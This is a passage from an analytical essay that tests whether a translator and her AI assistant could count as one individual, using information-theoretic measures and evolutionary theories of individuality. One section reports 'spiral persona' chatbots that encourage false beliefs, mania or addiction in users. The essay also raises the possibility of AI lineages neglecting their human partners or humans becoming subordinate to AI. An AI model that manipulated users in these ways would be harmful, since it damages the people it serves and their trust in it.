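In the simple configuration, the machine and the environment take random states. When the user began with little knowledge, they chose prompts at random, so the joint entropy of user and machine started high. It fell as the user learned that prompt 1 brought higher rewards. When the user began with good knowledge, the joint entropy started low and rose.

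Hu-Bolz and Stovold then gave the user a false belief by starting the estimate at 5 for the worse prompt and 0 for the better one. Under the softmax rule, such a user at first picks the better prompt less than 1 per cent of the time. Entropy stayed low with a weak machine but rose temporarily with a strong one while the user unlearned the belief. When they doubled the reward for good knowledge, the user quickly settled on one prompt and stopped exploring. They take this as a warning that early satisfaction with a chatbot can end a search too soon.

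They also strengthened the machine's influence on the user by changing its weight to −4. The mutual information between user and machine then increased over the run, even when the environment had a strong effect. Noise from the environment hid the dependence at first, but the user's learning recovered it.

Because the machine weight is negative (−4) and the table's prompt weight is only 2, a reply from the strong model never raises the user's chance of good knowledge and usually lowers it. Mutual information measures dependence whether it helps or harms the user, so a user can appear just as closely coupled to a machine that reliably misleads them as to one that helps them.

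In the full model, every run began in the same state, so the joint entropy of the three bits started at 0 and jumped as the runs diverged. A dynamic environment increased this entropy, and the stable machine reduced it. The mutual information between user and machine fell during the runs but stayed high with the stable machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold infer that the user and the stable machine become increasingly aligned and operate as "a cohesive unit with shared dynamics". They add that an AI system that never changes may hinder co-evolution with its user.

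The cohesive unit is the paper's main evidence that a human and a chatbot can become one individual. The runs show that a strongly weighted machine and its user become statistically dependent and that the environment affects how visible this dependence is, but they don't establish whether dependence makes the two one individual.

### Information shared at one moment

Hu-Bolz and Stovold cite the theory's definition of an individual, but most of their figures describe how much information the user and the machine share at the same moment, not how much they carry forward. They do not calculate A*, A or nC for the pair, or compare the pair with its parts. In the copyist and common driver systems, the translator and the notes share a full bit at every moment, but the pair carries no more information forward than either does alone.

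Living cells can also be correlated without being one individual. *Community First Theory* (2026) measured information in small groups of dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the time there were eight cells, 27 per cent were still correlated with their siblings, but they effectively determined their own futures.

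For the full model, Hu-Bolz and Stovold define a second measure, which in the notation used so far is

I(H';M'|H,M,E).

This measure is the information that the next states of the user and the machine share once all the present states are known. Under the equations, only the prompt can make it positive, because the program draws the user's next state and the machine's next state independently, given the present states and the prompt. If the user's present state determines the prompt, the measure is exactly zero, however strongly the user and the machine affect each other.

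A positive value therefore depends on the user choosing prompts at random. Suppose the translator tosses a coin each morning to choose between two prompts, and both her draft and the assistant's notes record which one she sent. The measure is then 1 bit, its maximum. But A* for the pair is 0, because each day's toss is independent and yesterday's draft and notes therefore provide no information about today's.

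If this is the measure that Hu-Bolz and Stovold plotted, it would explain why mutual information fell during the runs. As the user learned which prompt gave better rewards, the user's choice became less random, so there was less shared randomness to measure. The stable machine would keep high mutual information because, according to the table, it responds most strongly to prompts.

Both measures also appear in the earlier formula for the excess over the parts. The formula adds the conditional measure (without the extra condition on E) and subtracts the ordinary mutual information between user and machine at one moment. It also adds the two transfer entropies, which Hu-Bolz and Stovold report only for the parasite case. They treat the mutual information as evidence that the two are one, but in this formula, for a given amount of flow between user and machine, higher mutual information lowers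 the excess. As earlier examples showed, subtracting it can hide real cooperation.

### Testing the conclusion on the same model

Part of the missing test does not require a simulation. The pair is more closed than the user alone if the transfer entropy from machine to user exceeds the machine's own exposure to the world. In this model the environment never acts on the machine directly, so if the user's state determines the prompt, that exposure is zero and any transfer entropy from machine to user makes the pair more closed. Since A* cannot fall when a system grows, the search procedure that Krakauer and colleagues describe would never provide a reason to leave such a machine out, even in the low-coupling configuration. This result assumes that the machine gets information about the world only through its user.

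The excess is a more demanding test, and we can calculate it by hand for a reduced version of the model. We remove the environment, let the prompt equal the user's present state, and choose baselines that favour neither value of a bit. For high coupling, the rules become

p(h' = 1) = σ(1.5h + 6m − 3.75)

p(m' = 1) = σ(2h − 1).

The table gives the steady-state values in bits. The first four rows use the paper's weights for how each party depends on itself and on the other. The third row uses the machine from the dynamic-environment column, and in the last row that machine changes more slowly.

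| Version | Machine's weights (own state, prompt) | I(H;M) | A*(H) | A*(M) | A*(pair) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High coupling | 0, 2 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| High coupling, stable machine | 2, 5 | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.352 | 1.179 | 0.498 |
| High coupling, no response to prompts | 2, 0 | 0.132 | 0.147 | 0.160 | 0.784 | 0.477 |
| Low coupling | 0, 2 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
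| High coupling, slow machine, no response to prompts | 5, 0 | 0.526 | 0.492 | 0.613 | 0.899 | −0.206 |

In the pair with the highest excess, the user's and machine's states share almost no information at any one moment. The user takes on the machine's state and the machine tends to take on the user's, as in the earlier exchange of books but with noise. The pair that shares the most information has a negative excess, because the machine seldom changes and the user's state is mostly a copy of the machine's. Ranking these pairs by mutual information would therefore put the best candidate for one individual near the bottom and the worst at the top.

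With the weights printed for the stable machine, the pair carries about half a bit more information than its parts do, so Hu-Bolz and Stovold's conclusion may hold up under a proper test. But the excess is almost as high when the machine does not respond to prompts at all. In that case the user follows a machine that changes at random, whereas in the story the two adapt to each other.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* provides a model for the comparison. It used 10,000 simulations for each mutation rate to calculate A* for groups of species. It then divided each group's A* by the number of species in the group and compared the result with the score of a single species. Groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species at low mutation rates. Single species scored highest close to the mutation rate at which stable populations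 disappear. In a control version where every species affected every other equally, no organisation appeared beyond pairs.

In the table, this means dividing the pair's A* by two. The pair then scores higher than either member in every row except the last. Even the low-coupling pair passes, with 0.081 bits per member against 0.002 and 0.000 for the two members separately, so this comparison alone is a lenient test.

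A full test would use the original model with its environment and the prompts the user has learned to send. The three bits have only eight joint states, so an eight-by-eight table contains every probability needed to calculate A*, A and nC for the user, the machine and the pair. Krakauer and colleagues did a similar calculation for their own model. The table would also give the causal versions of the measures, since a researcher can start the program in any state.

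### Whether one-way flow makes a parasite

For the parasite case, Hu-Bolz and Stovold reduced the machine's weight on the user to 0.1, raised its weight on itself to 5, and changed the user's weight on itself to −2. The user's entropy stayed high while the machine's fell. Mutual information peaked early and then dropped, and transfer entropy ran mainly from user to machine. They infer that the machine uses information from the user to reduce its own entropy, and that it attends to the user only until it has learned to predict them. They call this asymmetry parasitic behaviour.

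Much of this pattern comes directly from the chosen weights, which make the machine's influence on the user tiny. Inside a logistic function, a term of 0.1 can change a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. If nothing else connects the two, less than 0.0005 bits of information flow from the machine to the user per step.

The machine's falling entropy does not require a user either. With a weight of 5 on its own state, no baseline and no prompts, a machine in state 1 has a 99.3 per cent chance of staying there, while a machine in state 0 has a 50 per cent chance of leaving. It ends up in state 1 about 98.7 per cent of the time, so its entropy is 0.10 bits, even if it started at 1 bit with both states equally likely. The machine also has no strategy or reward in the model, so the model does not support the idea that it stops paying attention once it has found the best strategy.

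Information often flows one way in harmless relationships. A student who writes down a lecture takes information from the lecturer and may give none back, but the lecturer still knows everything in the lecture. A tapeworm's host, by contrast, loses the nutrients that the tapeworm takes. To call the student a parasite, one would have to show that the lecturer is worse off.

Other writers who apply the word to AI include this condition. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* discusses "spiral personas", chatbot characters that many users began to meet around April 2025, and calls the relationship parasitism when it harms the user. It says most of these personas encourage false beliefs, push users toward mania or make them addicted to the chatbot. One user described feeling that the AI "becomes the other hemisphere of your brain", which sounds much like the third stage of the story. The harm in these cases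 depends on what the personas persuade people to believe and do, so it requires influence from the machine to the user.

Even there, some commenters dispute the analogy with parasitism. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 forum post, argues that users who believe a persona is sentient may be showing misguided altruism, and that hosts do not usually volunteer. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* (2026) distinguishes "economic parasitism" from "evolutionary parasitism", expects the economic kind to arise much more easily, and doubts that the personas evolve in a Darwinian way. Artificial-life researchers also have formal definitions of parasitism. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) defines it in a simulated chemistry through properties of the reactions and of the network they form.

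In Hu-Bolz and Stovold's story, losing the ability to work with the environment does harm the person, but the model has no variable for that ability. The parasite case is also nearly the opposite of the story, since a machine that hardly affects its user could not have made the user lose a skill.

The game already includes one possible measure of harm to the user, the user's long-term payoff. Running the same user with and without the machine would show whether the machine lowers it. In the full model's printed reward, the machine's state directly raises the user's reward, so a machine that settles in its strong state may leave the user better off, depending on the penalty for reading its replies. To capture the loss described in the story, the model would also have to give the user a skill that fades without practice. The test would then be to remove the machine and see how well the user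 manages alone.

Even a proven parasite could be part of one individual. Krakauer and colleagues call viruses parasites but still count them as individuals, including the parts encoded by their hosts. In the reduced model, with the parasite weights and a prompt weight of 2, the excess is only about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.498 for the stable machine. The parasite case is weak evidence for a merger because so little information passes between the human and the machine, whether or not the machine does any harm.

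### Missing data on users

Hu-Bolz and Stovold say the main drawback of their approach is that they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data. They planned user studies of the cycle of prompt and reply to estimate the probabilities that govern the user's next state, but they do not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Such studies would replace the assumed weights for the user with estimates from data. The machine's rule would also need to be checked against data, particularly its assumption that a chatbot learns about the world only from the person typing.

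## What measuring a real person and a real AI system requires

In the simulation, the user and the machine each had one bit, and the researchers chose what it stood for. A real translator and a real assistant have no predefined states, so someone has to decide what the assistant's state is and how to observe it before anyone can calculate A* or the excess over the parts for them.

### What counts as the AI system's state

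Several things could count as the state of an assistant built on a language model. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds to a text. Others are the text of the current conversation, any notes the assistant has stored about its user, and the files or mailboxes it can open.

The weights are by far the largest of these, but they carry no information forward. The developer keeps them fixed between updates, and everyone who uses the model shares them, so they have no entropy, either over one translator's history or across many translators with the same model. It makes more sense to treat them as part of the rule that turns the present state into the next one. They would add bits only in an ensemble of pairs that use different models.

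A chatbot that stores no notes has no lasting state except its weights and the transcript, which it rereads before every reply. But the translator wrote half of the transcript and can reread it too, so we could equally well treat it as part of her or of the environment. The result depends on this choice. Suppose that in the exchange of books, the assistant's queue is the last line of the transcript. Each evening the translator takes the book named there, and the assistant adds a line naming the one she has just put down. The values are in bits.

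| Transcript belongs to | A*(H) | A*(M) | A*(pair) | Excess | nC(pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The human | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translator's evenings are the same in all three rows. In the first, she and the assistant are as strong a candidate for one individual as two bits allow. In the second, she is a complete individual by herself, and the assistant is a tool without a state. In the third, the environment determines everything she does next.

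The search procedure that Krakauer and colleagues describe would move the transcript out of the environment, because doing so raises A* from 0 to 2 and lowers nC from 1 to 0. But it would also move a translator's notebook out of the environment. A study should therefore report the result for each assignment of the transcript, and an excess that appears under only one assignment is weak evidence of a merger.

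Using the whole transcript instead of its last line creates another problem, because any pair that talks for long enough would then get a negative excess, however closely the two work together. Each version of the transcript contains all the earlier ones, so it carries its entire contents forward, like the hard disk in the drawer. The translator also remembers some of it and, as with the copyist, every independent bit held in both her memory and the transcript lowers the excess by 1. If the assistant holds the transcript and she remembers 20 such bits, an excess of 2 becomes −18.

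A better variable is what the assistant would do next, such as whether it would propose a formal or colloquial translation of a given sentence. This summarises the transcript's effect without including every repetition. It fits the advice of Krakauer and colleagues to look for coarse variables that change slowly.

### What assistants keep between sessions

Leading assistants now store a good deal about their users. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics during a chat, such as a user's projects and preferred working style. This memory is on by default for personal accounts, and each project has a separate memory. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, share one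 memory, which users can edit topic by topic.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it does not retain every detail. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* described a background process that combines many conversations into one "memory state" and revises it as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is updated after the trip to say that they went.

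9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Gemini's use of past chats was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. For subscribers in the United States, Google also let Gemini use data from Gmail, Photos, search history, and YouTube history.

Stored notes are the best candidate for the AI system's state because they differ between users, change over time and affect later replies. ChatGPT had no such memory before April 2024, so the case for treating an assistant as having its own past is much stronger than it was a few years ago.

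Connected apps weaken the case for a closed pair. If an editor emails the translator a new deadline and the assistant reads the translator's mailbox, the environment affects the assistant without going through the translator. Hu-Bolz and Stovold's model excludes this direct influence, but each new connection exposes a current assistant to more of it and makes the pair less closed.

Background updates also complicate the choice of time step. If one step is a prompt and its reply, an overnight change falls between two steps and looks like an outside influence. A step of one day would include the change, but would average over everything the two did that day.

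A researcher also cannot see the whole memory of a commercial assistant. OpenAI warns that the memory summary it shows users can omit details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. The researcher will mistake whatever is missing for noise or for part of the environment. To record the full state, the researcher would have to run the assistant independently, for example by using a model with public weights and a program that copies its memory file before every reply.

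### How a short record creates apparent propagation

The simplest way to estimate A* is to count how often each transition between states occurs and treat these frequencies as probabilities. This gives values that are too high. If two people toss coins in separate rooms, the true mutual information between their results is zero, but a short record will almost always contain some chance pattern. Mutual information cannot be negative, so such patterns can only push the estimate above zero.

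The size of this error is easy to approximate. Counting N observations of a variable with K possible values gives an entropy that is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. For A*, we add the entropies of S and S' and subtract their joint entropy, which has K² possible values. The three errors combine to

(K − 1)² / (2N ln 2).

Suppose the translator and the assistant have four possible states each, which makes 16 joint states, and a researcher observes 200 turns. The error is then 15 × 15 / (2 × 200 × ln 2), or about 0.8 bits. The formula is only rough here, because most of the 256 possible transitions occur once or never. If all transitions are equally likely, an exact calculation gives about 0.9 bits. A pair whose states were chosen at random, independently at every turn, would therefore appear to carry about that much information from one turn to the next, even though it carries none.

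Subtracting the parts removes little of the error, because the error for each member alone is only 3 × 3 / (2 × 200 × ln 2), or 0.03 bits. By the same formula, the pair would have a false excess of about 0.75 bits, close to the highest excess in the reduced version of the simulation, 0.849 bits. Short records can therefore falsely suggest a merger.

More observations reduce the error, but the number required rises quickly with the number of states. Bringing the false excess below 0.05 bits takes about 100 steps when each member has two states, about 3,000 when each has four, and about 56,000 when each has eight. At 100 exchanges a day, 56,000 steps would take more than 18 months, and the translator's habits would probably change in that time. These figures assume independent steps, but successive turns of a conversation resemble each other, so 200 turns provide less evidence than 200 independent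 observations.

### Shuffled and time-shifted comparison data

Researchers can measure the error instead of relying on a formula, for example by shuffling the record so that each present state is followed by a next state from some other moment. Shuffling removes any real connection between present and future but keeps the number of states and observations the same. The researchers then average A* over several hundred shuffled versions to estimate how much of it comes from counting alone, and subtract that average from the A* of the original record.

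Shuffling also destroys each member's own memory. If two strangers each retain one bit of information, the real record gives an A* of 2 and the shuffled records give almost 0. A higher value for the real record therefore shows that information persists, but not that the two form one individual.

To test the connection between the translator and the assistant, one can shift the assistant's whole record by, say, 50 turns relative to the translator's. This preserves the patterns within each record and changes only their alignment. If the excess is just as high after the shift, it did not come from the pair's interaction. The shift has to be longer than either member's memory, and it should not match a regular cycle such as a week, because Mondays would still be compared with Mondays.

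A time shift also removes the effect of a shared deadline, so it cannot separate an interaction from a common cause. To separate them, one could combine the translator's record with the record of a colleague's assistant working on the same book on the same days. Any excess that remains after this swap comes from the shared circumstances.

### Ten AI agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used shuffled data to test whether groups of AI agents are more than collections of individuals. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether each round's total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if they react differently.

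Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona, and 200 in which the agents also had to think about what the others might do. One test measured the synergistic information that two agents' present guesses provide about their next guesses. Another tested whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate predictions. Both tests concern a system's own next state, so they are more relevant to the theory of individuality than most research on teamwork with AI.

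Riedl concluded that the groups can have properties that their members lack. Individually, 32 per cent of the groups had a significant result on the test for pairs of agents. Only 3.5 per cent did on the test of the group's error, which is fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the positive result on that test comes from combining all 600 groups. Riedl also ran a stricter version of the test for pairs, which divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that follow the feedback mechanically. Only the groups whose agents had to think about the other agents passed it.

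Both tests have a weakness, which shows in the case of two strangers who each keep 1 bit. The strangers never interact, and their excess is 0. But Riedl's main definition of redundancy, the original one by Williams and Beer, treats equal amounts of information as the same information, so it gives the strangers 1 bit of shared information and 1 bit of synergy. The alternative definition that Riedl used as a check gives the same result.

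The test of the group's error has a similar problem. If the group variable is the sum of the strangers' two bits, it carries 1.5 bits forward, and each stranger's bit predicts 0.5 bits of it. The score of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 looks like emergence.

Comparison data could correct for this if they preserved each agent's own memory. Riedl's main text describes such data, but the appendix describes shuffling blocks of rounds for all ten agents together, which destroys most of that memory too. Riedl subtracted each agent's linear trend over time, which removes lasting differences between agents, but the results still do not clearly rule out ten separate agents that each have some memory and react to the same feedback.

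### Three meanings of synergy

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely to compare their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system has synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They add that their theory does not determine what the parts are, which outcome to predict, how long a time step is or how to define redundancy, so researchers should justify these choices and try at least one alternative.

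When measuring a human and an AI system, the choice of outcome matters most. People use "synergy" to mean better joint performance, information about an answer that is available only from the two together, or information that the pair carries into its own next state. Only the third bears on whether the pair is one individual.

Simple examples show how much these can differ. In the first three rows of this table, a person and an AI system answer a series of unrelated questions together, and neither keeps anything from one question to the next. The person, working alone, is right half the time. In the second and third rows, the AI system is also right half the time, independently of the person. Synergistic information follows the BROJA definition, and both it and the excess are in bits.

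| What happens | Correct answers | Synergistic information about the answer | Excess in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person copies an AI system that is right 75 per cent of the time | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| The pair succeeds if either is right | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| The pair succeeds only if both are right | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| The translator and the assistant swap books every evening | – | – | 2 |

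Copying improves performance without any synergistic information. The third row has as much synergistic information as the second, but its pair does worse than either member alone. The exchange of books has the largest excess, but it doesn't necessarily improve any translation.

### What people and AI systems contribute to an answer

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) measured joint performance and synergistic information using data from 667 people. The participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, alone and in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both AI models from 2024.

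People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Using GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Using Llama raised it by 16 points, although Llama alone was right on only 39 per cent of the questions. People also improved on questions that their AI model could not solve alone.

This last result is good evidence that people did more than copy. Riedl and Weidmann strengthened it with another dataset, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw fixed advice from an AI system that they could not talk to. People with advice gained only on questions that the system got right, and did worse than people alone on all 23 that it got wrong, so the conversation itself seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann suggest, however, that people adapt to current models but the models do not adapt to them. If so, these conversations largely lacked the process in Hu-Bolz and Stovold's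 story, in which each side keeps reshaping the other.

The analysis used 3,038 trials in which 343 people answered a question alone and then again with AI. It split the information that two sources provide about whether the final answer was correct. The sources were whether the person's first answer was correct and whether the AI model gets that question right by itself more than half the time. After correcting for sampling error with shuffled data, the analysis found positive synergistic information overall and on the medium and hard questions. The first answer also provided unique information, but the AI model provided none.

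The weak point is the variable for the AI model, which represents the model's average accuracy on a question, not what the model wrote to this person. Two people who received opposite advice from the same model on the same question have the same value. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this and say it partly explains why the AI model's unique information is zero. They also argue that it makes their synergy estimate conservative, because the real conversation contains more information.

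That does not always follow. Suppose people always submit whatever the AI model's last reply recommends, and that this reply depends partly on the answer they bring to the conversation. Suppose also that the person's first answer and the model's usual answer are each right half the time, independently of each other. The reply is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. When only one is right, the reply matches the person's first answer 70 per cent of the time.

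When the calculation uses the AI model's usual accuracy, it gives 0.17 bits of synergistic information, 0.32 bits unique to the person and none unique to the AI model. Riedl and Weidmann found the same pattern. When the calculation uses the actual reply, it gives 0.61 bits unique to the AI model and no synergistic information, because the reply alone determines the final answer.

Riedl and Weidmann ran a further check that would catch this example. In 1,395 trials where the person's first answer differed from the model's, they added the rate at which people kept a correct first answer to the rate at which they adopted a correct AI answer. The two rates add up to 1 if people keep or switch answers without regard to which is right. The actual sum was 1.47, so someone was telling correct answers from wrong ones, but it could have been the AI model. If the model recognises a correct answer when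 the person proposes it, people who just copy the model's last reply would also pass the check. Reading the replies would show whether this happened.

Even a perfect version of this analysis would not measure individuality, because it examines the pair's final answer to one question rather than the state in which the pair begins the next. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI system merely brings out something the person already knew. That is reasonable for a theory of teamwork, but a good interviewer does the same without becoming one individual with the interviewee.

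### How much can pass between a person and a machine

Apart from the effect of anything that reaches both members from outside at the same moment, the excess can be no larger than the information that flows between them. Human reading and typing speeds therefore limit the excess. A survey by Zheng and Meister found that people produce about 10 bits per second in many different activities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this is the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. For typing, the rate depends on how many characters the person types per second and how unpredictable those characters are.

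*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure of 10 bits is contested and reports 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and about 39 for speech. Bergey and DeDeo, in *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), estimated only about 13 bits per second for conversational English, because they excluded what a listener can predict from the preceding words. Their approach is closer to transfer entropy, which also excludes what the receiver could already predict.

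Suppose that the translator spends half an hour reading the assistant's replies at 45 bits per second and half an hour typing at 10. At most 81,000 bits flow to her and 18,000 to the assistant, about 12 kilobytes in total. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper estimate of the brain's storage capacity based on 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at about 5 bits each, which is about 5 billion times as much as the hour of conversation.

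If the translator's state included everything in her brain, the conversation would contribute almost nothing to it, but a single message from the assistant could completely determine a state that consists only of the book she is working on. The limit on human speed therefore does not rule out a merger, but any large relative excess will depend on describing the person very coarsely.

The actual flow is probably far below these limits. When the translator pastes a contract into the chat, thousands of words reach the assistant in a second, but they come from the publisher and her state predicts few of them, so they count mostly as exposure to the world. As the assistant's notes about her improve, her messages also become easier to predict and provide less new information. Growing familiarity can therefore reduce the transfer entropy from her to the assistant, even when it feels like a merger.

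*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) estimates these flows from text. A language model predicts a speaker's next message twice, once with the other speaker's earlier messages and once without them. The difference between the predictions estimates the transfer entropy in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, an average of 1.70 bits per token flowed from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 flowed back.

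This method avoids counting rare states because the language model supplies the probabilities. Goodall and colleagues mention that it could be applied to conversations between people and AI systems. It would measure the flow in each direction, but not A* for the pair or its members. A pair with substantial flow can still have a negative excess, as in the exchange with memories.

### A study of real pairs

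To measure what a pair carries into its own next state, researchers could follow translators who each work with an assistant that the researchers run themselves, saving its notes and conversation at every step. It would be sensible to start by recording one bit for each member, showing whether it chose a formal or a colloquial translation. Before each session, the translator would translate a short sentence alone, and a copy of the assistant, started from the saved state, would translate the same sentence. Using a copy keeps the measurement from changing the assistant, although the translator may remember her choice.

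The choice has to be one on which both members vary, since a settled habit has no entropy. Two sessions a day for 100 working days would provide 200 steps. If neither member's past predicted anything, sampling error would still produce a false excess of about 0.025 bits, give or take about 0.014, so a real excess of 0.1 bits should be detectable. The researchers should calculate the excess separately for each translator and then average the results, because pooling the records first would count lasting differences between translators as information carried forward.

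They would report A* for the translator, the assistant and the pair, along with the excess and the flow in each direction, over one, two and three sessions. With a log of editors' messages and everything the assistant opened, they could also estimate nC. They should repeat the analysis with the transcript assigned in turn to each member and to the environment, and compare the results with time-shifted records and with assistants swapped between translators working on the same book.

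Before using real data, researchers could test their program on simulated strangers, exchanges and copyists, for which the correct values of the excess are 0, 2 and −1 respectively. Riedl and Rosas recommend a similar check with standard examples such as the exclusive-or rule.

Observation alone would not show whether the assistant's stored notes cause the excess, so some sessions, chosen at random, should start without them. Commercial products already allow something close to this. Claude's users, for example, can turn memory off for a single chat, but only before the first message. If the excess disappeared in these sessions, the notes would be helping to produce it. If it stayed the same, the translator's own habits or her surroundings would more likely explain it.

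The researchers would also need other pairs for comparison, because the theory gives no threshold for individuality. Some translators could work with a human colleague and others with a paper glossary that they update themselves. The glossary's state would be the version that its latest entry recommends. If the excess were as large with a glossary as with an assistant, anyone who counted the translator and the assistant as one individual would have to count the translator and the glossary as one too.

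## Whether the pair must also reproduce as a unit

Even if a study found that translators and their AI assistants carry far more information forward together than separately, many evolutionary biologists would not call each pair an individual, because the pairs do not reproduce. By their criterion, composites are new individuals when they vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that natural selection can favour some over others.

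Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) gives honeybee colonies as an example. Colonies differ, they can produce new colonies, and the new colonies resemble the old one because they descend from the same queen. Each bee is also an individual, so here too one individual can contain others.

The model case for a human and an AI system becoming one individual is the eukaryotic cell, the kind of cell found in animals, plants and fungi. It began as two unrelated microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, which may have exchanged chemicals for a long time without becoming one individual. Once the bacterium lived inside the archaeon, they multiplied together, and selection acted on them as a unit. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy and has lost most of its own genes. Biologists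 call a union of unlike partners an "egalitarian" transition, although here one partner ended up controlling the other.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, proposed that people and AI could follow a similar path as they come to depend on each other. Signs of this dependence include AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, and the loop in which people train AI systems that then change how people behave, both mentioned in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). But depending on each other doesn't mean that people and AI reproduce as a unit. People also made language, depend on it and teach it to their children, yet Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, lists it among the innovations that have not produced a new evolutionary individual.

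### Three routes to a composite with offspring

In an "autogenic" transition, a lineage makes the new component itself, as people make AI, instead of merging with an outside partner. Such a component can evolve independently. A contagious cancer of dogs, for example, began as an animal's own cells and has since spread from dog to dog, mutating and undergoing selection, and it still harms the dogs. A component can form a new individual with its maker only if it becomes part of how the maker reproduces. Rainey considers three ways AI might do this.

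The first is persistent AI, which improves through retraining but has no offspring. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. Such a system can influence which people have children, for instance by shaping how couples meet, but only the people reproduce. If the translator has a daughter, the daughter may use the same assistant as everyone else, but she inherits nothing from her mother's assistant. No pair descends from another pair, so there are no inherited differences between pairs for selection to act on.

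Rainey and Hochberg had used a global AI system of this kind, "nonreplicating, yet unified in function", to introduce their idea. Rainey's 2026 paper is stricter and concludes that such systems mostly fall short of full evolutionary individuality. It allows a borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system. People's reproductive success would then depend on the system, but the composite would still not reproduce.

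In the second route, AI systems would replicate with variations, compete, and form lasting partnerships with people. This is the closest parallel to the origin of the eukaryotic cell, and it could produce a composite individual. It would also involve conflicts, since an AI lineage might spread faster by neglecting its human partners. Schönfeldt, a researcher at the University of Vienna, writes that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could enter such a transition. One difficulty is that the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell came to divide together, whereas software can copy itself many times within one human generation.

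Rainey considers the third route, inherited AI, the clearest candidate. In the 2023 version of the proposal, a law requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to their children's devices, so nothing has to enter anyone's genes. The translator's daughter would receive her mother's notes, change them through her own use and pass them on, so new pairs would descend from earlier ones.

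Copying alone would not be enough for selection, which also requires differences that affect how many children people have. A note about the translator's preferred sentence rhythms would probably not affect that number, but advice about health or finding a partner might.

One objection is that none of this is special to AI, since parents can also leave their children tools. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, but replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so person and AI could adapt to each other much faster. This is mainly a difference of speed, so if families had to hand down annotated dictionaries, and the annotations affected how many children people had, a person and a dictionary would meet the same criterion.

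A composite could also be larger than a pair. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a translation agency's routines and knowledge, the owners could create a similar agency in another city by copying the system and hiring new translators there. Selection could then favour agencies that produce faithful copies of themselves, and translators would keep their jobs insofar as they followed the system. Each translator would be a replaceable part, so the individual would be the agency rather than the pair formed by a translator and the AI system.

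The theory does not guarantee that people would control such a composite. Rainey warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". In 2023, Rainey called some transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Society notes in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) that the 2026 paper does not predict one.

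### Scaffolds

The law that makes parents copy their devices is a scaffold because it gives pairs a line of descent they could not maintain themselves. Rainey argues that natural scaffolds can start a transition in the same way, and gives the example of a pond where microbes form mats around reed stems. Each mat grows from a single cell and eventually collapses under its own weight. A cell from another mat can then settle on the empty reed and start a mat like the one it came from. The mats vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, but only because the reeds keep them apart.

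Rainey also reports an experiment with an artificial scaffold. The researchers put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, otherwise identical, into each of 60 small wells. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every two days, they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started two new communities from each of the others, using samples of about 100 cells. This selection maintained yellow communities through 35 rounds. When the researchers instead chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every community.

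At the start, the red and green cells did not interact, so whether a new community resembled its parent depended largely on which cells happened to be sampled. Rainey expects further selection to favour cells that interact in ways that make the resemblance more reliable. In computer models, this selection can lead to communities that still resemble their parents after the scaffold is gone. Biologists then call the scaffold "endogenised", because the group now does what outside conditions used to do.

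### Passing one criterion and failing the other

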